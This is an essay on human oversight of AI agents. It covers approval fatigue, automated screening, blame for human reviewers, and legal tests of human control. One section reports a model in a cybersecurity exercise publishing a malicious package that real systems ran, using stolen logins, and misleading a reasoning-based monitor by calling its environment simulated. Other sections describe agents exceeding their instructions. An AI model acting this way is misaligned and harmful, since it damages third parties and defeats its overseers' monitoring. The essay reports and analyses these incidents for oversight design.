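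Small risks accumulate over a long run. If one action in a thousand would do serious damage, a run of 200 actions has about an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one. Other harms come from a combination of actions. An agent might export a customer list to a spreadsheet, move the spreadsheet to a shared folder, and later open that folder to an outside contractor so that he can read a different file. Each step is ordinary office work, but the contractor can now open the customer list. To catch the problem at the last step, the user has to remember what she approved an hour earlier.

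Asking a person to approve more of an agent's actions can make the agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a coding agent that requests five approvals a day with one that requests five hundred, and argues that the second can do worse because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything. On this view, a designer has to ration the reviewer's attention as well as work out which actions are risky.

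### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they are willing to reject something they can read and have an opinion about.

Anthropic directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 testers through a research firm. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

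Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing approval requests with automated screening. The testers also worked in a practice environment, on code that wasn't theirs, so a bad decision had no consequences for them.

Independent studies have found higher catch rates. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but many did so partly by blocking safe commands too. Only 21 per cent caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

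In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Study | Who reviewed | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
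| Anthropic | Paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Volunteers | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approving every action | People outside the software industry | 39% | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Players of an online game | About 34% | About two thirds |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. For example, some of Yan's participants may have wanted the lounge pass they hadn't requested, but nobody wants a command that wipes a disk. Still, people did much better in the three studies where at least a third of the requests were bad. Wauters points out that bad requests are rare in real work, so the lowest figure in the table may be closest to how well developers review requests late in the day.

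In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent said they read approval requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approved by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had grown less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers, and nobody checked their answers against what they did.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. A later Anthropic article reported that by August a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

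Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic thinks these users have moved from approving each action (acting as a "gate", in Baum and Laux's terms) to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong (acting as a "switch").

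This could well be an improvement. A developer watching the agent work can notice that it is rewriting the wrong part of a program, even if every command looked fine. She can also save her attention for the parts she knows are difficult.

But the rise in interruptions is small compared with the growth in agents' freedom, as The Decoder noted in its report on the study. Interruptions per turn are also a poor measure of interruptions per action. Suppose a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain twenty. At the rates Anthropic measured, the new user interrupts once every 100 actions and the experienced user once every 222, even though the experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often per turn.

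Most interruptions seem to have purposes other than preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help to continue by themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

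*AI Agent Autonomy*, an independent study by Jellyfish Research, examined Claude Code records from companies that use the firm's analytics service. It defined a turn as a stretch of work bounded by the user's input, and counted supervision as low when the user was active for at most 30 per cent of a turn. Supervision was low in 9 per cent of the shorter turns but 83 per cent of the very longest. This result partly follows from the definition, since a user who often steps in can't produce a long turn. The records also can't show whether an inactive user was watching the screen.

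In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2 per cent of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents and 52.3 per cent check the result afterwards, but 40.2 per cent sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring. One developer said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything."

Whether interruption is the better form of oversight therefore depends on whether the user is watching and can undo what the agent has done. Interruption suits coding because developers can test code before release and restore earlier versions. But when an agent sends an email or pays a bill, the message or money has gone by the time the user notices a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues add that current agent products mostly lack the tools users would need to audit the work, though companies keep telling users to check it.

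### Alternatives to approving each step

Designers can place human control at points other than the approval of actions. The table shows six alternatives for the invoice job, in which the agent tries to email raw invoice rows to the auditor.

| Method | What it could stop | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access and spending | Emails to anyone but the auditor, or any payment | Forbidden data sent to the permitted auditor |
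| Approval of a plan | A plan to send the full invoices | A departure from the plan after the agent reads the vendor's note |
| Approval of irreversible actions only | The email, if the user knows what is in the file | The earlier copying of the rows, which she could have undone |
| Automated screening | The email, if the software tracks where the data came from | Harm that resembles what the user asked for |
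| Checking a sample afterwards | The same mistake next month | This month's email |
| Stop or undo | Further emails, and changes to files | An email the auditor has already opened |

**Limits** are unaffected by fatigue, so they apply as strictly to the two-hundredth action as to the first, but someone has to maintain them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated area of the computer, as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Limits also fail when they are wider than the task. One developer in the interviews gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. A spending cap has to apply to the running total, since an agent limited to $50 per purchase can spend $1,000 in twenty purchases.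 Even a good cap would not have prevented the purchase of the $25 lounge pass, because the amount was so small.

In Yan's experiment, users who set their own standing rules blocked about 40 per cent of the actions they had not requested, while users who had no rules and were asked to approve each step blocked 59.6 per cent. The first group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until the agent made a request, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Part of this group joined after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The result still suggests that people find it hard to commit themselves in advance, even when they dislike being asked.

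**Approving a plan** gives the user something she can understand before the agent has done much work. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, although many may be rejecting safe plans because they prefer a different approach. A plan can't cover what the agent will discover while working. The invoice agent's plan would have been harmless, because the vendor's note changed the agent's course later. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake might force them to start again.

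**Asking users to approve only irreversible actions** would save the most attention. Anthropic estimated in its February study that 0.8 per cent of actions taken through its service for developers were irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). At that rate, a run of 200 actions would produce one or two requests, and a user could spend five minutes on each and still finish sooner than by glancing at all 200. But Anthropic's model made these estimates by looking at actions one by one, so they don't cover individually harmless steps that do harm in combination. Reversibility also depends on circumstances, such as whether anyone has kept a backup.

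Some users already work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four coding sessions in parallel without approving each step, but goes back to reviewing individual actions when the work affects other teams.

**Automated screening** has replaced step-by-step approval as the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans. The agent can read files and edit within the project without screening. A second AI model checks riskier actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. If the second model blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty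 in a session, the software prompts the user.

In the experiment with paid testers, this screening stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so using both checks would have stopped few more. Anthropic also reports that flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm more than twice as often as flagged sessions with screening. That comparison is less convincing, because people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work.

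Screening does worse on the mistakes agents make when they are trying to help. In an earlier test, screening missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code overstepped its instructions. Usually it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant, so asking her should help most in these cases.

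Having a model screen an agent's actions before people review them may help less than one would hope. In Yan's experiment, a model did this for one group of participants and correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to them, but they still approved 46 per cent of those actions. Hossain and colleagues got better results from software that traced where each file's contents came from and could block an action. In their tests with one agent, the share of harmful actions that went ahead fell from 43.3 to 5 per cent.

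**Checking a sample of runs afterwards** shows an organisation how often its agents go wrong, and gives the reviewer time to read a whole run in order. It is poor at finding rare failures. A company that reads one run in twenty will probably miss any particular bad run, though if there are twenty bad runs, it has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. Logs are useful only to people who can interpret them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how oversight could get worse as AI systems become more capable.

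**Stopping an agent** has to work even when the agent ignores instructions. A stop control like the one described in Article 14 should therefore cut off the agent's access to tools, which would have saved the rest of the researcher's inbox. Undoing an action is the only one of these methods that can repair damage, but someone has to notice the damage first.

### A hacking exercise on the real internet

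Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in simulated networks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what happened when a misconfiguration left some of these networks, built with an outside partner, connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access.

In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, a public library of code that programmers download. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for a phone number to get one, and then for money to pay for the number. It found a free email provider and published the package, which stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used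 login details from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

No one approved any of these steps. Anthropic reported in its September assessment that the runs in this and three similar incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, with no human messages during them. Staff found the first three incidents only in July, when they searched 141,006 past runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its own models. Six of those runs had gone wrong. A reviewer who read a random one in twenty of the runs would have had only about a 26 per cent chance of finding any of the six.

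Before the exercise, an engineer could have tested whether the machines could reach the internet. During it, anyone following the log would have seen a model in a supposedly sealed network trying to buy a phone number. A rule requiring approval before publishing would have held up the package until someone approved or rejected it.

That person might well have approved the upload. Everyone involved believed the network was closed, so uploading the package would have looked like a clever move in a game. She would have checked the request against the same false information it was based on, just as a reviewer checking the Minab school against the outdated target database would have. To refuse for the right reason, she would have needed independent evidence, such as a record showing that traffic was leaving the network.

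Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't have revealed that fact, because the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tested monitoring software that relied on such reasoning, and the software treated the claim as true and missed the incident. The screening in Claude Code, which ignores the agent's explanations and evaluates its actions, would have blocked two of the first three incidents.

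## Who takes the blame when a person has signed off

If someone had approved the malicious package that Anthropic's model uploaded during the hacking exercise, her name would have been in the log. An investigator would probably have started with her, although she would have had the same false information as the model and somebody else had left the network connected to the internet. People who write about responsibility for automated systems have two opposite worries about cases like this, that nobody deserves the blame and that the blame falls on whoever was nearest.

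### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that keep learning in use can create a "responsibility gap". We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. A learning machine may do things that neither could foresee, and Matthias argued that blaming them would then be unjust. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon bombs soldiers who have already surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it would make its own choices, the commander didn't pick the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

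The size of the gap depends on how much a person has to foresee before others may blame her. A commander may not know that her drone will hit a particular van. But if tests showed that one strike in fifty goes wrong, she knowingly exposed people in the area to that risk, and others can hold her responsible for doing so. Holding people responsible for the risks they knowingly impose closes much of the gap, but not when nobody could have estimated the risk.

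*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) raises the opposite worry. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over what it did. This protects the system's reputation. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France jet in 2009.

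Airline pilots face this risk. Software controls an aircraft for most of its flight, but Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that American regulations and courts hold the pilots responsible throughout. In return, the regulations make the captain the "final authority" over the aircraft. That authority helps a crew less when they have to take over suddenly, with confusing instruments and a few minutes left.

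Both problems can occur in the same case. If designers, buyers and managers each contributed a little to a failure, none of them looks clearly guilty. The victims, the press and the employer still want somebody to answer for it, and they can point to the person whose approval is on record.

### Laundering

Accountability laundering means using a person's nominal sign-off to move blame away from those who designed, bought or deployed the system. Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a related wrong in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. Someone launders her agency when she has a technology or process act, obscures her own responsibility for the result, and lets its involvement keep others from demanding an account. One of their examples is the use of algorithms to evaluate schoolteachers. A school district that dismisses a teacher and says only that the algorithm rated her poorly hides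 its own decision to rely on that rating.

In agency laundering, the organisation shifts responsibility onto the machine, whereas in accountability laundering it shifts responsibility onto the person who approved the machine's output. An employer could do both with the same rejection by telling the applicant that the software scored everyone objectively and telling the regulator that a recruiter made every decision.

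To prove that an organisation laundered blame through a reviewer, an investigator would have to show that the reviewer lacked the time, knowledge or authority to decide otherwise, and that the organisation knew this or could easily have found out. The investigator would also have to show that the organisation used her approval to deflect questions about its own choices. Her signature on a harmful output isn't enough, because she may simply have been careless. Shift records, quotas and tests of how often reviewers catch errors can help show what the organisation knew, and its statements to courts and journalists show how it used the approval.

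Crumple zones can arise without anyone planning them. A manager who notices only afterwards that a subordinate's signature protects her from blame, and says nothing, has still taken advantage of it.

Uber's defence in Amsterdam, which relied on its Kraków review team, met only part of this test. Uber cited the team to argue that Article 22 didn't apply, not to blame the reviewers, and the court's finding against Uber didn't depend on what its managers knew about the reviews.

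### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Some months before the crash, it had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. It thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

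In 2019 a prosecutor announced there was no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

She doesn't quite fit Elish's description, because she could have braked. The result is troubling because Uber could also have prevented the death. People who watch a car drive itself for hours tend to stop paying attention, and Uber relied on her attention anyway, after removing the colleague who might have told her to put the phone down. Her conviction may be fair taken alone, but prosecutors convicted only the person with the least say in how the tests ran.

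### The Autopilot verdict

A year after the death in Tempe, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

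In August 2025 a federal jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, and McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The trial judge upheld the award in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

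The plaintiffs said the car should also have had a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups with an interest in limiting such claims replied that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They added that braking for objects beside the road can make a car stop unnecessarily and cause a collision behind it.

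These arguments are good on braking but weaker against the camera, which is meant to correct a driver before he reaches for the phone. The groups also say that nobody needs a warning that distracted driving is dangerous. But the law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* explains that the punitive damages depended on whether Tesla's marketing had suggested that the system could do more than it safely could. A driver who knows that distraction is dangerous may still believe that this car will keep him safe.

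Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in the Florida Senate in March 2026.

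A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed a crime, while a civil jury can divide the fault between several parties, so these two cases are not evidence that the law has become harder on companies. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury assigned it a percentage of the fault. Settlement remains common. Tesla turned down an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported, but in September 2026 it settled another suit over a fatal Autopilot crash before a jury could hear it (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

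### A signature that carries a duty

A signature can still create real accountability if the law requires the signer to check the work and the signer is able to do so. Lawyers who file AI-written briefs are close to an ideal test of this. A lawyer has the training to spot a bad argument and can look up every case in a source the AI didn't write. She can refuse to file, and she knows that an opponent has a reason to look for her mistakes.

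Under Rule 11 in American federal trial courts, a lawyer who presents a document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule predates generative AI but applies no matter who or what wrote the document, so signing without checking is itself a breach.

The first prominent case, *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, concerned a brief that cited seven fake decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and the answer was yes. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm.

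Many recent errors are harder to spot. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief containing 16 fabricated quotations, most of them attributed to real cases. The court found that the lawyer had used AI for much or all of the brief, had not verified the result, and then gave evasive answers about it (Elrod, 2026, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*). The court had earlier considered making lawyers certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but dropped the idea because existing rules already required accuracy.

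Courts also punish lawyers who sign filings without reviewing them. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a software vendor's list of 19 American matters, includes *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, in which eight of the nine cases cited in a filing did not exist. The lawyer who drafted it paid $3,000, and two others who had signed without reviewing it paid $1,000 each. Their nominal signatures did not protect these two lawyers, though an employer may hope that a nominal reviewer will take its decisions outside Article 22.

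Judges don't always go this far. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules and a judge fined only two. The third said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he accepted responsibility. Leniency makes sense given how little time he had, though he had the authority to refuse to file the brief.

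Even here, some of the consequences fall on people who could not have checked anything. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal court permanently dismissed the plaintiff's claims after her side's lawyers filed briefs citing 15 nonexistent cases. Nebraska's Supreme Court dismissed a divorce appeal in similar circumstances. Rule 11 doesn't apply to the companies that sell the tools. *Commit or Abstain? (2026)* cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. Lawyers should check the tools' answers, but a seller that promises they won't need to has contributed to the error.

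### Have sanctions reduced the errors?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material. Vaquill AI counted the American decisions in it that involved lawyers. Law360 Canada published a separate count of Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations, whether or not a lawyer had filed them.

| Decisions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
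|---|---|---|---|
| United States, involving a lawyer | 14 | 207 | 361 by 10 October |
| Canada | 7 | 80 | 24 by 10 March |

The American cases came more than twice as often in 2026 as in 2025. Penalties also rose, and the lawyers in *Couvrette* owe about $110,000, mostly for the other side's legal fees. A lawyer sanctioned by a Colorado federal court in 2025 received a second penalty in 2026 for a new citation error.

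So sanctions have not stopped the problem, but we can't tell whether they have reduced it, because these are counts of decisions and nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI. If that number tripled between 2025 and 2026 while the cases a little more than doubled, the share of AI-assisted briefs with a detected error fell by about a quarter. Judges and opponents have also become more suspicious, which increases the count even if lawyers behave no worse. Decisions come months after the filings, so some of the 2026 cases concern briefs filed before the heaviest penalties. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* notes that the federal courts keep no central record of sanctions and calls for a law requiring one.

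Judges are pessimistic. The Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem is "getting worse—not better", and the Sixth Circuit that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Even a larger fine may do little to deter lawyers who think they won't get caught or who sincerely trust the tool. The lawyer in *Fletcher* apparently learned of her errors only when the court listed them.

Most of the people who cite invented cases in court filings are representing themselves. In Vaquill AI's October count, they accounted for 885 American entries, while lawyers accounted for about 587. *Who Checks the Citations? (2026)* explains that these litigants have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case. Holding them to the same duty as lawyers punishes them for failing to do a check they had little means of doing.

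Several states are considering requiring more explicit promises about court filings. Texas has proposed that whoever signs a filing should state that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. That might remind some lawyers to check, but it mainly repeats a promise they already make. Software that checks whether each cited case exists would catch errors like those in *Mata*, but not a false quotation from a real case.

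Sanctions provide real accountability because they identify and penalize someone who could have prevented the error, and sometimes compensate the opponent. The evidence that they prevent future errors is much weaker, even in a profession where the signer has nearly everything a reviewer needs.

### What the person is there to do

A lawmaker who requires a human in the loop may have several purposes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles for that human. The last column of the table covers whether a nominal signer could fill each one.

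| Role | What the person is there for | Could a nominal signer fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catching errors and bias | No |
| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it fails | No |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons that make a decision legitimate | Only in appearance |
| Dignitary | Sparing people from treatment by a machine alone | Hardly |
| Accountability | Bearing liability or censure | Yes |
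| Stand-in | Showing that someone has addressed the concern | Yes |
| Friction | Slowing the process down | A little |
| Warm body | Keeping a job for a person | Yes |
| Interface | Helping people deal with the system | Sometimes |

Two of the roles that a nominal signer fills best are taking the blame and serving as proof that the organisation did something. These are the roles most useful to an organisation under criticism. The people affected by its decisions mostly need the roles at the top of the table. A rule that requires a human without specifying her role encourages the organisation to choose the cheapest one.

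Crootof and colleagues warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness, assuming the combination will have the strengths of both. The mammography trial shows that a combination can do better, but the researchers had organised the whole job around the combination. Crootof and colleagues therefore want the law to regulate the human and machine as one system.

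Taking on liability can be a legitimate role. A surgeon or an engineer accepts personal responsibility in exchange for pay, insurance and the power to refuse, but an office worker who approves 1,000 outputs a day has usually not been offered those terms.

### Liability for makers and deployers

*Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to the people outside it who make choices about the product. Unlike a reviewer, those outside the loop can change the design or the staffing. The article also describes how contracts limit AI companies' liability for the harm their products cause. A hospital or small employer may find that it has accepted all the risk of a model it can't inspect.

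Recent law deals with the responsibility gap more directly than with crumple zones. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But defendants may still present evidence that someone else was at fault. For example, an agent might email a supplier's raw invoice rows to an outsider after its user approves the message. If the supplier sues, the agent's maker can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that the user should have read the request more carefully.

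Europe's approach is better for victims in this respect. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Under such a rule, Tesla would have owed the Key Largo victims all of the $129 million in compensation and could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee. The directive covers individuals' injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a job applicant whom software wrongly rejected. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

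Neither law was written only for agents. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that agents should not become legal persons and that people remain responsible for what agents do. They also think that technical limits on how programs interact may restrain an agent at least as well as the law restrains a human agent. Ordinary rules already cover some agent-like mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer after its website chatbot misinformed them about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

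The business groups supporting Tesla object that heavy liability will make companies leave out safety features, because including some driver assistance can lead to claims that the car should have had more. This fear is reasonable where damages are unpredictable. It is a weaker objection to making a company pay for its share of the harm, because otherwise the victim or the reviewer bears that cost.

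### Records, and the right to refuse

Liability rules work only if a court can find out who had control. For each approval, an organisation could record how many other cases the reviewer handled that day, how long this one was open, what evidence she could see, and whether she had the power to reject it. With this record, a court could avoid blaming a reviewer who had an impossible workload and still identify one who had an hour and didn't look.

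However, the organisation keeps these records and could use them to discipline slow reviewers, and it has little reason to document its own failings. The Amsterdam court's approach to Uber suggests putting the burden of proof on the company instead. If an employer can't show that its reviewer had time and authority, a court could treat the approval as the employer's decision alone.

Like Poland's employment advisers, a reviewer may have the formal power to reject an output but need protection before she can use it. A law could forbid retaliation against reviewers who reject outputs in good faith, and the log could record what happened to each rejection. If managers overturned one, they would have to explain any harm that followed.

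Such protection doesn't help a reviewer who fails to notice the error. It can also make her too cautious. If she is blamed for every bad output she approves but never for blocking a good one, her safest course is to block whenever she is unsure. The pharmacist who already blocks about 10 good drafts a day might block 200, delaying good advice to customers.

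## Can one threshold serve every purpose?

Suppose a company's AI agent drafted 40 rejections of job applicants and an image for a recruitment leaflet, and a manager approved all 41 in six minutes, about nine seconds each. Whether she had enough control depends on what the answer will be used for. The table compares the main legal tests.

| Test | Purpose | Moment of control | What the person must do | Who must prove it | Consequence of failing |
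|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Reward whoever originated the expression | While making, arranging or editing the work | Determine enough of the expressive elements | The person claiming the copyright | Nobody owns the machine's part |
| UN weapons report, September 2026 | Keep attacks lawful | Mostly before launch, sometimes during the mission | Exercise control and human judgment, directly or indirectly | No agreed rule, so states largely judge themselves | None under the report, which isn't binding, but an unlawful attack still breaks existing law |
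| GDPR, Article 22 | Protect people from significant decisions that nobody considered | Before the decision takes effect | Consider the case, with the competence and authority to change the result | The organisation, according to the Amsterdam court in the Uber case | The decision is solely automated and needs an exception |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Reduce the risks of high-risk systems | In the design, then throughout use | Make oversight possible (provider) and assign competent people with authority (deployer) | The provider before sale, after which authorities check documents and logs | A breach, even if every output was right |

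In copyright and in the Uber case, the party that benefits if the human role looks large has the burden of proof. An army that wants to field a new weapon benefits in the same way, but the report gives no outsider the power to demand proof from the army.

### Choosing and approving

In the table's sharpest contrast, the US Copyright Office gives a person no authorship for choosing one finished output, while approving or refusing one is a standard form of oversight. Both positions are reasonable, because the choice determines whether the output is released but doesn't change its contents. A loan applicant needs someone who can stop a wrong refusal, regardless of who wrote the letter. Copyright is a right over the contents, so it belongs to whoever determined them.

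Authors and overseers also differ in how much the machine may influence them. Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that an artist often doesn't know what she wants until she sees what the system produces. She may drop her original idea because of an unexpected output and still be in control, as long as she can evaluate the new direction, reject it, and take the work somewhere the system didn't suggest. But if a loan officer drops her original opinion because of an unexpected score, she may be showing automation bias.

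Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgment alongside a machine from people who think through the machine, like a surgeon who sees a patient's organs as a digital image laid over the body. An artist can work either way, but an overseer who sees the case only through the system has lost much of her value as an independent check.

### Forty rejections and a picture

The manager cannot claim authorship of the leaflet image, because she only accepted it. Spending all six minutes on it would not have changed that. Competitors may copy the image, but the company owns the leaflet's text if an employee wrote it. Nobody owns the wording of an agent's rejection letters either, but that matters less because few people would want to copy them.

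Under Article 22, the result depends on who decided which applicants to reject, which the log doesn't record. If the manager had already read the 40 applications and made the decisions, the agent only wrote the letters, and six minutes may be enough to check the names and the tone. If the agent decided, nine seconds per letter is hardly enough to read the letter, let alone the application. The rejections would then be solely automated, and the company would need an exception to make them lawfully in the EU. In Britain it could make them, but would have to tell the applicants and let them contest the result.

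If the agent chose whom to reject, it would probably also count as a high-risk system under the AI Act, whose duties for hiring software begin in December 2027. The manager's speed wouldn't itself be a breach. A regulator would ask whether the software let her overrule a rejection, whether she had the training to recognise a bad one, and whether the instructions called for a full reading. The provider might have met all its duties under the Act even if the employer allowed her only six minutes.

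The weapons criteria apply only as an analogy, since the law of war doesn't cover rejection letters. They would shift attention to the limits set before the agent started. Suppose the company had confined it to one vacancy for a lorry driver, to 40 letters, and to applicants who had said they had no lorry licence. The manager could then have foreseen the results well enough without opening any letters. The British data protection regulator would probably agree in this case, because the software would only be enforcing a fixed requirement. If the company had instead told the agent to reject "weak" candidates, the cap of 40 would have limited the harm but wouldn't have helped her foresee who would suffer it.

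### The human share of information

A common measure would make these results easier to compare. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for text, based on how much less surprising the output is given the person's input.

Multiplying the probabilities that a language model gives to each successive token produces p(y), the probability of the whole text y. The text's information content is I(y) = −log₂ p(y), measured in bits, so every extra bit means that the text was half as likely. This is also roughly the number of bits a computer would need to store the text if it used the model's predictions to compress it. Repeating the calculation after the model has read the person's input, x, gives a second and usually smaller number, I(y|x). The human share is the proportion of bits that the input saved:

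(I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

If a text takes 1,200 bits to encode without the prompt and 900 with it, the prompt saves 300 bits and the human share is 25 per cent. Over many inputs and outputs, the share is the average number of bits saved, I(X;Y), divided by the average information content of the outputs, H(Y).

To test the measure, the researchers took news articles, poems and abstracts of papers and patents. They had language models generate new texts from progressively less human material: first a full text to polish, then a summary, then a title. The measured human share fell at each step. They also had people compare 1,500 pairs of texts and say which had the larger human contribution, and their answers matched the measure's scores 95.93 per cent of the time. The comparisons were fairly easy, because the researchers chose only pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 percentage points.

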